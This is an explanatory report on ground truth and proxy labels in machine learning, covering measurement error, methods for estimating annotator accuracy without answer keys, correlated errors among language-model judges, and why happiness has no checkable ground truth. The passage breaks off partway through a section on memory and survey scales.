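# Ground truth and proxy variables in training statistical and machine learning models

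## What is ground truth, and why does a model need a measurable target?

Ground truth is the set of recorded values that people treat as correct when they train or test a model. It may be radiologists' written diagnoses for a program that reads X-rays, or readings from a grain scale for one that forecasts harvests. Fitting a model requires recorded values, but for many of the things people would most like to predict, such as how happy someone is or how much medical care a patient needs, no direct record exists. Modellers then record something related and fit the model to that.

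### Fitting a model to recorded values

Most such models come from supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with the answer the model should give. The input, X, might be the pixels of an image or a person's age and income. The quantity to predict is the target variable, Y, and its recorded value for one example is that example's label. A model is a formula f that turns X into a guess, f(X). The formula contains adjustable numbers, two for a straight line and billions for a large neural network. A loss function compares the guess with the label and returns a penalty that grows with the difference between them. Fitting, or training, consists only of changing the adjustable numbers to lower the average penalty over the training examples, apart from technical additions that keep the formula from becoming too elaborate.

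The commonest penalty for numerical targets is squared error, (Y − f(X))², and a few lines of algebra show where it leads. Take all the examples that share one input x, and suppose the model must give them a single guess, c. Call the average of their labels m. Then:

average of (Y − c)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − c)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the labels around their average, and it does not depend on c. The second is zero when c equals m and positive otherwise. So the best guess is the average label among examples with that input, written E[Y | X = x]. A flexible enough model with enough data will come close to that average at every x. Other losses lead to other summaries of the recorded Y. Absolute error leads to the median label, and the logarithmic loss used for yes-or-no labels leads to the proportion of yeses.

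Now write Y* for the construct, meaning the thing people actually want to know. It appears nowhere in the calculation. Whatever connection the model has to Y* comes through the labels, and supervised learning, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out, simply assumes that the labels measure the concept accurately. Survey researchers and psychologists have long worked without that assumption. They write each recorded value as a true value plus an error, Y = Y* + e, where e is the measurement error. Put that into the result above and the model's target becomes

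E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

With enough examples, label errors that average zero at every input cancel out. Chew and colleagues give the example of a person who watched three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. A model fitted to many such answers would still centre on three. Errors that lean in one direction do not shrink as examples are added. With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes can bias the result. If clerks flip one label in ten at random, a true proportion p comes out as 0.1 + 0.8p.

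### A worked example: wheat yield from a satellite

Suppose an agricultural agency wants to predict wheat yields from a satellite's greenness index, which runs from 0 to 1. In this invented example, staff cut and weigh the crop in six fields. Two fields with a greenness of 0.4 yield 3.8 and 4.2 tonnes per hectare, two at 0.6 yield 5.5 and 6.5, and two at 0.8 yield 7.7 and 8.3. The average yields for the three pairs are 4, 6 and 8, and the straight line with the smallest squared error is yield = 10 × greenness.

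Suppose the agency had avoided the expense of weighing by asking farmers for their yields, and every farmer reported 10% more than the field produced. The averages become 4.4, 6.6 and 8.8, and the best line becomes yield = 11 × greenness, so the model learns to overestimate yields by 10%. The error isn't visible on the chart, because the reported yields scatter around the new line just as the weighed yields did around the old one.

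The usual safeguard is a held-out test. Modellers keep some labelled examples out of training and then compare the model's guesses with those labels, which exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples. Say the agency holds out two fields, one with a greenness of 0.5 and a weighed yield of 5.2, the other with 0.7 and 6.8. The farmers report 5.72 and 7.48. The line fitted to reports predicts 5.5 and 7.7, and the line fitted to weights predicts 5.0 and 7.0. The average errors, in tonnes per hectare, are:

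| Model fitted to | Error against weighed yields | Error against farmers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed yields | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Farmers' reports | 0.60 | 0.22 |

An agency that has only the reports can calculate only the right-hand column, where the inflated model looks nearly three times as good as the accurate one. A hundred thousand more reports would not help, because a country whose farmers report honestly and whose fields yield 10% more would produce exactly the same data file. No statistic computed from greenness and reports can distinguish the two countries, so someone has to weigh some of the wheat.

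People who map land from satellite images face a version of this problem when they check a map against imperfect field records. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, notes that such studies typically treat the reference data as perfect, and uses simulations to show that errors in those data can make a map's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

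### Constructs, proxies and a term with two meanings

In the wheat example, the weighed yield was close to the construct itself, though scales drift and grain holds water. The farmers' report was a proxy, a measurable variable used in place of a construct. A measure's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the construct it is supposed to measure, and this can be high for one purpose and low for another. The farmers' reports rank the fields perfectly, so an agency deciding which district to inspect first could use them as they are. An agency that used them to decide how much grain to import would import too little.

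Wheat is an easy case because it can be weighed. Chew and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach (2021), who argue that many failures of fairness and validity in machine learning come from a mismatch between constructs such as "toxicity", "risk" or "merit" and the proxies that represent them. No instrument measures merit directly, so we can't check how far its proxy is off.

"Proxy variable" also has an older meaning in statistics, and the two are easy to confuse. In a regression textbook, it usually means a stand-in for a missing predictor. For example, an economist who wants to know how much a year of schooling adds to wages would like to hold ability constant, but can't observe it and uses a test score instead. Here the proxy replaces a predictor, while the target, wages, may be measured accurately from tax records. A poor proxy distorts the coefficients, which are supposed to give each predictor's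 separate effect.

By "proxy," machine learning researchers more often mean a stand-in for the target, Y. If greenness is a weak predictor of crop yield, the model's predictions will be poor, and a held-out test against weighed yields will reveal this. But if the label itself is a stand-in, the held-out test uses the same stand-in, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the real target.

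### Targets that nobody labels

Much of modern machine learning does without human labels but still needs a measurable target. Language models are the main example. The training procedure takes a passage of text, hides the next word, has the model assign a probability to each possible word, and scores the result against the word the writer used. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own labels. Jaton (2024) writes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* that output targets in self-supervised learning serve only to evaluate the algorithm. That is right about targets from human annotators, but the hidden word is also a target, and training uses it to compute the loss at every step.

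This ground truth is a nearly flawless record of which word came next in text that people wrote. Where writers commonly repeat a misconception, the best next-word predictor repeats it too, because the loss does not measure truthfulness.

A program can check whether a sum is right, who won a game of chess, whether software passes its tests, and whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. In tasks like these, the result of the check serves as the label, so nobody has to label each attempt. For a formal proof, the label matches the construct almost exactly, provided that the theorem was stated correctly. The match is looser for software, because the label records whether the program passes certain tests, while the user wants a program that works. How closely the two match depends on how the tests were written.

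Clustering needs no target. A clustering algorithm sorts examples into groups whose members are similar, by a measure of similarity that the analyst chooses. It will return groups from almost any data. Applied to satellite readings of farmland, it might return three groups, which could correspond to three crops, three soils, or early, middle and late sowing. The readings alone can't show which, so someone has to compare a group with a source outside the data before calling it "wheat". The Laboratory for Applications of Remote Sensing's *3rd Quarterly Progress Report* (1969), from Purdue University in Indiana, describes an early example of such a comparison. The laboratory's researchers used clustering to find field boundaries in readings from an aircraft, and printed the resulting map beside an aerial photograph so that readers could compare them.

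### How the term travelled

The Purdue group worked in remote sensing, the measurement of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Machine learning took the phrase "ground truth" from that field. Woodhouse (2021) traced its history in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*. The phrase appears in an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison, where it means a fundamental truth. In American intelligence documents from early 1964, analysts of aerial reconnaissance used it in its modern sense, for what was actually on the ground below the aircraft, including hourly weather reports and photographs of each target. It appeared in a civilian conference volume in 1965. Woodhouse could not find the first use but thinks a military origin most likely.

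In early remote sensing, the phrase "ground truth" was fairly literal. For a flight in May 1969, the Laboratory for Applications of Remote Sensing marked out 237 fields in about 24 square miles and used some of them to train a classifier, a model that assigns each example to a category. Using readings in five wavelength bands, the classifier scored 94% on its training fields and 80% on separate test fields. Held-out tests are meant to reveal this kind of gap. Even the staff who walked the fields had trouble telling rye, oats and wheat apart, and they suggested flying earlier or later in the season.

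People have questioned the term "ground truth" for nearly as long as civilians have used it. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already fallen into disfavour, partly because the people collecting ground truth sometimes got it wrong, and proposed "surface observations" instead. Hoffer also separated what a visitor could see or measure in a field from what only the farmer or agronomist could supply, such as the seed variety, planting date and fertiliser, so even then ground truth depended partly on what people reported.

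The term spread anyway. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 articles in remote sensing since 1965 with the term in their title, abstract or keywords, and another 27,348 in other disciplines, of which 22,302 were in computer science and engineering. Its meaning changed as it spread. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* cites a source from 1977 that already treated an original image as the ground truth. In remote sensing, according to Gil‑Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, the term distinguishes direct observation on the spot from readings taken at a distance. In machine learning it distinguishes the outputs that a model's makers expect from those the model produces, and the expected outputs can come from any source, even if nobody observed anything directly.

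Woodhouse wants to retire the term "ground truth". In measurement standards, the equivalent term is "accepted reference value", meaning a value from a method that people trust more than the one being tested. Woodhouse allows that "ground truth" may have some validity in crop mapping.

### Ground truth as something people build

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) take the criticism further in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, arguing that people construct every ground truth, including those taken directly from instruments. Somebody decides where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them, and different decisions produce different ground truths for the same task. Later users often can't see these decisions. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, but its makers labelled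 mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which ones these were. Models trained on this dataset to detect poisonous mushrooms are therefore partly detecting mushrooms whose edibility was unknown in a field guide.

To help prepare for a European rover, a team built a system that classifies terrain in satellite images of Mars. *Jezero crater, Mars* (2022), which applied the system to a different landing site, reports that the team defined 14 types of surface and assigned them by hand to the pixels of 1,504 image squares, each 128 metres across. Högberg and colleagues report that the model reached only 74% accuracy, so the team made a second ground truth that grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, and a newly trained classifier reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing how it will be used. Mission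 planners would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which distinctions between terrains they can do without.

The team's own account differs in two details. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues, 2020) reports both figures from one final run of one model, and the figures are averages of "intersection over union" rather than ordinary accuracy. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the human and the model assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. If people mark 100 pixels as boulders, the model marks 100, and 80 of these coincide, the score is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

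Merging the classes raised the model's score by 18 points without new training, because confusing two classes within a merged group no longer counted as an error. Barrett and colleagues explain that most of the confusion was within these groups because many of the surface types shade into one another without a sharp boundary. When they checked sample locations, 53% were classified correctly at the pixel level, 72% when they judged the landscape of the area as a whole, and 88% when they also merged the classes. The same model's scores therefore ranged from 53% to 92%, depending on what its makers counted as correct.

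Högberg and colleagues use such cases to develop the concept of "situated reliability", the idea that a model is reliable only for the setting in which people built its ground truth. They cite Shimron and colleagues (2022), who studied public collections of MRI scans whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. Test scans held out from the old collections would have had the same flaw as the training scans, just as the held-out farmers shared the flaw in their dataset.

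They also answer several opposing views, some more convincingly than others. They argue that more data, or more kinds of data, would not solve the problem, because no amount removes the dependence on earlier choices. The wheat example supports this, since a million inflated reports would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong line. They concede that documenting every choice takes a lot of work, but call it necessary. They also recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, but they give no figures for the cost, which could be prohibitive for a small team.

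Högberg and colleagues' reply to the most basic objection, that good datasets represent natural facts and are not constructed, seems weaker. They answer that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but it shows only that the choice of Y was open, not that there is no fact for Y to get wrong. One of their own examples depends on there being such a fact. In a catalogue of new craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if the archive held images from before and after the impact, so, as they say, some fresh craters were probably recorded as not fresh. This makes sense only if a crater has an age regardless of what the catalogue records. For craters and wheat, their argument is best taken as a warning about the gap between Y and Y*. It is stronger where people doubt that a single Y* exists.

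Radiologists reading the same scan disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may read it differently a second time. This evidence supports Högberg and colleagues in rejecting the remaining view, which treats the expert who supplies the labels as an oracle who is always right or a neutral sensor that only records what is there.

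## Can a true label be recovered when the people who label disagree?

When two radiologists read the same scan differently, at least one of them is wrong, and whoever is assembling the dataset usually has no better diagnosis to consult. The common remedy is to collect several labels for each example and keep the most common one. Statisticians can often do better by using the pattern of disagreement across many examples to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Their methods assume that each example has one correct label and that annotators make their errors independently.

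### Where disagreement comes from

Chew and colleagues divide the measurement error in a label into three parts:

error = item difficulty + annotator tendency + passing noise

The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for any annotator to label because it doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that a lack of vitamin D makes fractures more likely. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still click the wrong button at the end of a long session.

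Breaks and shorter sessions reduce momentary errors, training reduces some annotators' biases, and a difficult item may need clearer instructions. Hiring more annotators averages out momentary errors, and also biases if they differ from person to person, but it does little for an item that nearly everyone mislabels in the same direction.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Doctors who question the same patient often record different histories. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. The problem looks circular. With the true labels in hand, anyone could count each annotator's mistakes, and with the error rates in hand, anyone could work out how much weight each vote deserves. Dawid and Skene's method starts from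 a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each true category. Calculate also what share of items falls in each category.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item. This is proportional to the category's share multiplied by the chance, for each annotator in turn, of giving the label that annotator gave.
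4. Return to step 2, counting an item with an 80% probability of "yes" as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half the items are truly yes, and three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both kinds of item. The best annotator says yes to an item and the other two say no. If the truth is yes, the first is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds in favour of yes are therefore

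(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 9 × (2/3)² = 4

and yes has a probability of 0.8, although the majority says no. Six annotators of accuracy 0.6 would have to vote together to outweigh the best one. Majority voting among these three gets 79% of items right, which is worse than ignoring the two weaker annotators altogether. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work a similar case with unequal categories, in which the majority's label has a probability of only 0.11.

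The example assumed that the accuracies were known. If they aren't, and the procedure starts from majority votes over a very large number of items, the first accuracy estimates are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, because step 2 scores the two weak annotators against a majority that they often form themselves. When the best annotator disagrees with the other two, the estimated probability that the best annotator is right is then 31%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and in this example the probability rises to 41% in the second round, passes 50% only in the sixth, and eventually approaches 80%.

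Because the method estimates separate error rates for each true category, it can also use annotators who would be excluded on accuracy alone. If someone says yes far too readily, each yes is weak evidence, but each no is strong evidence. If someone says yes to 90% of items regardless of the true label, their labels provide no evidence, and the method gives them no weight.

### Reading accuracy from agreement

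It may seem suspicious that labels alone can reveal who is accurate. A calculation with pairs of annotators shows how. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and multiply two annotators' labels for the same item. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Write s for twice an annotator's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. The three annotators then have s values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If they make their errors independently, the average product for any pair is the product of their s values:

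- first and second: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- first and third: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- second and third: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

An analyst who sees only the labels can calculate 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 by counting agreements. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both weak annotators:

0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 = 0.8²

So the first annotator's s is 0.8 and their accuracy is 0.9. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same system of equations to estimate the accuracy of cheap, rough sources of labels without repeated guessing.

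Two annotators are too few to determine how accurate each one is. An average product of 0.16 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 as well as it fits 0.7 and 0.7. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues that, in medicine, researchers cannot estimate the error rates of two fallible observers from their agreement, but can do so with three independent observers. Its example is three radiologists who evaluated a series of patients.

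Even with three annotators, the equations have a second solution in which every s is negative, meaning that every annotator is usually wrong, so the analyst has to assume that the annotators do better than chance. Weak annotators also make the estimate unstable. With 100 items, the standard error of that 0.04 is about 0.1, and roughly a third of such samples would give a negative number and no sensible answer. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 items.

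Many projects calculate only an agreement score, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that two annotators who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. Accurate annotators can also score low on measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. If 95% of items belong to one category and two independent annotators each label 90% correctly, they agree on 82% of items, but their chance-adjusted score is only about 0.25 out of 1.

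Passonneau and Carpenter applied Dawid and Skene's model to 45 English words, with up to 25 online workers choosing the dictionary sense of each occurrence. The model assigned most occurrences a sense with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional approach. However, that certainty is reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold, mainly the assumption that, given the true sense, workers make errors independently of one another.

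### When annotators share a mistake

Independence here means that, among items with the same true label, knowing that one annotator made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether another did. Suppose the third annotator copies the second. The average product of their labels rises from 0.04 to 1, while the other two products stay at 0.16. The first annotator's s² is now 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, which gives an estimated accuracy of 58%, even though this annotator is the best of the three. The second's is 0.16 × 1 / 0.16, which gives an estimated accuracy of 100%. The third gets the same estimate, though both are right only 60% of the time. The three equations still have an exact solution, so solving them doesn't reveal the error.

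Reweighting annotators can't correct a mistake they all share. For example, if the instructions define "toxic" as "contains a swear word", careful annotators will make independent errors in applying that definition, and the method will accurately recover which comments contain swear words. It finds the hidden category that best explains the labels, but the labels can't establish whether that category is a valid measure of the intended construct.

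Language models used as annotators are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because many learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these questions. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so choosing the most accurate models for a panel can make their votes less independent.

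In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even without shared errors, as the three annotators above showed. But 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions, so shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall. The paper concludes that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers recovers what the models collectively know, but the failure of majority voting, which is only one such rule, doesn't establish that.

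Rules that model the dependence have had some success. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a number for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes move together, and in the fullest version this number can differ between items whose true label is yes and those whose true label is no. They also prove that adding judges can't fix a method that assumes independence. To illustrate, suppose nearly all the judges vote the same way on each toxic comment, yes on four in five and no on the rest. On harmless comments they lean towards no but are more divided. Each judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes independence treats near-unanimous noes as overwhelming evidence that a comment is harmless. If half the comments are toxic, it mislabels 10% of all comments however many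 judges vote. A method that models the dependence treats near-unanimity in either direction as a sign of toxicity, and its error shrinks towards zero as judges are added.

They then tested six language models as judges on three tasks, fitting each method without the true labels and using those labels only to score it:

| Task | Fullest dependence model | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simple majority |
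|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Is a summary accurate? | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The gains are substantial, but so are the remaining errors.

### Correct averages from incorrect labels

Researchers often need only an overall comparison, not the label of any particular text. For example, a political scientist may want to know whether campaigns run more positive advertisements on Facebook than on television. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) addresses such comparisons. Even labels that are 90% accurate can distort them, because the errors may be related to what the researcher is studying. If a language model tends to misread short advertisements, and Facebook's are shorter, some of the measured difference between the platforms will come from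 the model's errors.

This method needs at least three imperfect labels for each text and no gold standard. Dawid and Skene assume that the labels are independent of one another among texts with the same true label. This method requires independence only among texts that also share the same observed features, such as length, writing style and the other variables in the study. Two language models may therefore both make more errors on long texts, provided that the analyst accounts for length. Each label must carry some information about the truth, and the analyst must know that at least one labeller is more likely to answer yes when the true label is yes than when it is no.

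The method first estimates each labeller's true-positive rate (how often it says yes to a true yes) and false-positive rate (how often it says yes to a true no), allowing both to vary with the features. It then rescales each label, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

corrected label = (label − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If labelers say yes to 90% of true yeses and 10% of true noes, the correction replaces each yes with 1.125 and each no with −0.125. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 over many true yeses and 0 over many true noes.

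Since the estimated rates will be slightly off, Egami and Shin combine the labellers' corrected labels in a way that cancels small errors. They multiply the labels in pairs and in threes, then take three times the average pair product minus twice the average triple product. Suppose there are three labellers and the true label is yes. If one labeller's corrected labels average 1.01 instead of 1, and the other two average 1, the pair products average 1.0067 and the triple product averages 1.01. The combination then averages 3.02 − 2.02 = 1. The researcher uses this combination in place of the true label in the regression.

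Egami and Shin designed a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements so that the labels satisfied the independence assumption. When they took a majority vote of the three best labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true Facebook effect in only 1.8% of 500 runs, compared with 94.8% for their own method. Even with 15 labels, the majority-vote intervals contained the true effect in only 53.8% of runs.

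A harder test used 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, with labels from three language models and no guarantee of independence. The question was how an accusation of wrongdoing by prefecture officials affects whether a complaint gets reported upwards. Experts had labelled every complaint, which supplied a benchmark:

| Source of the labels | Estimated effect | Intervals containing the benchmark |
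|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | (the benchmark) |
| One language model, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, Egami and Shin's method | −0.84 | 86% |
| Language models plus 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The method removed most of the damage, but its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, as we would expect if the models still shared some errors. Two of the three labels came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, although Egami and Shin advise researchers to choose models from different families or treat related models as a single source.

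An analyst with exactly three yes-or-no labels can't test the independence assumption. At any given value of the features, three labels yield seven free proportions, and the model has seven unknowns, so no proportions are left over for a test. With a fourth label, there are 15 free proportions and nine unknowns, and the six extra proportions make a test possible. Passing the test doesn't prove independence. When there is serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting a small gold-standard sample, which permits corrections that don't need the assumption.

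### One truth, or one for each annotator

The report so far has assumed that each item has one correct label. This assumption suits tumours and ballot counts better than toxicity. Balasubramanian and colleagues used annotators' votes as the true toxicity labels, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so. For half of the sampled comments, between a quarter and three quarters of annotators had chosen "toxic", so being "correct" on many of these meant matching the majority of a divided panel.

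Chew and colleagues allow for a different truth for each annotator by adding a term to the shared one:

annotator's truth = shared truth + that annotator's stable interpretation

An error is then a label that differs from the annotator's own settled view. Two people may have different thresholds for calling "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and both may label it without error.

Chew and colleagues test which account fits a task by having labellers judge one another's labels and measuring what the verdicts depend on. If there is one truth and some items are hard to label, most of the variation in verdicts should lie between items. If people hold different truths, the variation should lie mainly between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, because like-minded people will keep approving each other's answers.

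They applied the test to VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged everyone's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. In a typical case, they accepted about 90% of them. On the log-odds scale, acceptance varied most between judges (variance 1.16), followed by items (0.94), labeller–judge pairs (0.23) and labellers (0.02).

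Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a shared one, but the figures seem more mixed. By their own criterion, the variances for labellers and pairs should be far larger than the variance for items, but the variance for items is four times the variance for pairs. The judges differed most, but a strict judge and a lenient one may agree on the answer and differ only in how good they think an explanation has to be. Also, in four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own work.

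A second analysis, which counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, supports them better. The odds of such an error were about a third lower for items on which annotators had accepted more than one answer, so people tended to stand by their answers where others saw things differently. But a consistent annotator can still be wrong, since someone who misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them again two months later. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable patterns of agreement can come from a shared shortcut, shared training or a divide between experts and novices, and they describe their test as evidence for individual truths rather than proof of them.

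### Should anyone average the disagreement away?

Traditional practice treats disagreement as noise. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the ultimate goal of annotation as a single high-confidence true label for each item. Researchers who study subjective tasks have moved toward treating disagreement as signal, an approach that *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes as "now established" in that field. They usually call such disagreement human label variation.

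One reason to keep the disagreement is that combining labels can erase the minority's judgement. Some phrases are acceptable in one group and offensive in another, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a hate-speech model trained on combined labels may reproduce the majority's perspective. Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. If three annotators out of ten recognise a slur that the other seven don't know, the method will estimate that the three raise too many false alarms, and will give their votes less weight on other comments as well.

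Averaging also discards information about how contested an item is. If 60% of people hear anger in a sentence and 40% hear sadness, no single label can match more than 60% of them, so a model that falls short of perfect agreement on that sentence has not necessarily failed. A small panel can hide this disagreement, since three people drawn at random from that population would be unanimous 28% of the time. Disagreement can help even when there is a fact to recover. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) cites work by Cheplygina and Pluim showing that annotators' disagreement about medical images is useful for classifying them.

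However, some disagreement is error, so a dataset that preserves all of it also preserves careless mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for keeping variation, cites an analysis of two collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those disagreements were purely annotation error. This is evidence against treating disagreement as error by default, but a large dataset could still contain thousands of mistakes. Variation also does not always follow social groups. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns the unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast, and notes that researchers have not connected differences in how people read these links to demographic factors. One way to distinguish a different reading from a mistake is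 to ask annotators for their reasons, as VariErr's makers did.

Keeping the disagreement is technically easy. Modellers can train on every individual label, so that the model learns the proportion of annotators who said yes, or predict each annotator's answer separately. But the proportion is useful only if the annotators resemble the people whose views matter, and four annotators are too few to represent a country. Someone may also have to make a single decision based on the result. A moderator, for example, has to either remove a comment or leave it up, even when annotators are split 60 to 40.

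Much of the dispute goes away once the people commissioning the labels specify the question. "Does this comment break rule 4?" has one answer if the rule is clear, and Dawid and Skene's method is a reasonable way to estimate it. "What share of adult readers would find this comment toxic?" also has one answer, but it is a proportion, which a majority vote would discard. "Does this comment offend you?" has a separate answer for each reader, and other people's labels can't show whether that answer is right, just as they can't for a person's report of their own happiness.

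## Why is there no ground truth for happiness?

Nobody can directly observe another person's happiness to check whether their "7 out of 10" is right. Modellers therefore can't get ground-truth labels by waiting or paying for them, as they usually can for other variables. Surveys rely on people's own answers instead, and researchers disagree about which conclusions those answers can support, especially conclusions drawn from converting them to numbers and comparing the averages of two groups.

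### Late, costly and uncheckable labels

A bank that makes five-year loans must wait five years for complete labels showing which of this year's borrowers defaulted, and it never gets labels for the applicants it turned down. It might instead train a model to predict missed payments in the first six months. Missed payments are a proxy for default, but the bank can check them against actual defaults later.

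Whether a lump is cancerous is a fact, and a hospital can establish it with a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Biopsies are expensive and carry some risk, so doctors reserve them for patients they are already worried about, and pathologists sometimes make mistakes. Even so, a well-funded research team can compare a cheaper label with the biopsy results of a few hundred patients and find out how often the cheaper label is wrong.

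Researchers cannot check feelings directly, however much time or money they spend. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, call feelings "intrinsically uncheckable in any direct way". Researchers can compare one sign of happiness with another, such as smiling, friends' opinions, hormone levels or, for Facebook's happiness index, the words in people's posts. But Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, point out that there is no domain in which anyone knows a person's true happiness. Two signs that agree may both track happiness, or they may share a bias, like annotators who make the same mistake.

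### What surveys ask

"Happiness" can also mean several things. The OECD (2025) divides subjective well-being into affect (feelings and moods), life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). A parent of a newborn may score badly on affect and well on the other two, so a modeller who wants to predict "happiness" has to choose among at least three constructs.

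Researchers can measure affect by sampling it repeatedly during the day. A participant's phone sounds at random moments, the participant rates how they feel right then, and the researcher averages the ratings over a week or two. Participants have to remember very little, but the interruptions are a nuisance, and people are unlikely to answer in the middle of an argument or a swim.

The simplest way to measure life evaluation is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Close to 90% of OECD members collect life satisfaction data in national household surveys. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the American psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, uses five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The Cantril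 Ladder asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on.

Fewer countries measure eudaimonia, which What Works Wellbeing's *Subjective wellbeing measurement across the globe* describes as feeling that what you do is worthwhile.

### Why a person's own answer might be the truth

If someone sincerely says they are miserable, a neighbour who points to their good job and happy marriage has shown at most that the misery is surprising, not that the person is wrong. A researcher whose brain scans suggest the person is happy has not proved them wrong either. As Kaiser and Oswald explain, anyone who concludes that happiness is visible in some part of the brain or bloodstream must first have assumed that reported happiness is meaningful. Researchers trust such measurements because they agree with self-reports,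 so they have little reason to reject a self-report when the two disagree.

The case is even stronger for life satisfaction, because it is a person's own judgement of their life. A researcher who replaced that judgement with a formula based on income, health and friendships would measure how well people's lives match the researcher's idea of a good life.

By this argument, people are the authority on how they feel, but a survey records only the number they choose. Someone can know that they are fairly content without knowing whether their 7 means the same as a stranger's 7, or their own 7 ten years ago. People can also distort their answers for an interviewer. Some may have no settled opinion of their life until they are asked for one, so the question partly creates the answer. Self-report is therefore best seen as a gold standard, meaning the best available measurement of a construct, which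 may still contain error.

### Memory, wording and the use of scales

Any question about the past depends on memory, which is selective. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended on the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes, and little on how long the procedure had lasted. They are therefore a biased measure of the total pain that patients went through, but they are what a researcher should record if the construct is how patients look back on the procedure.

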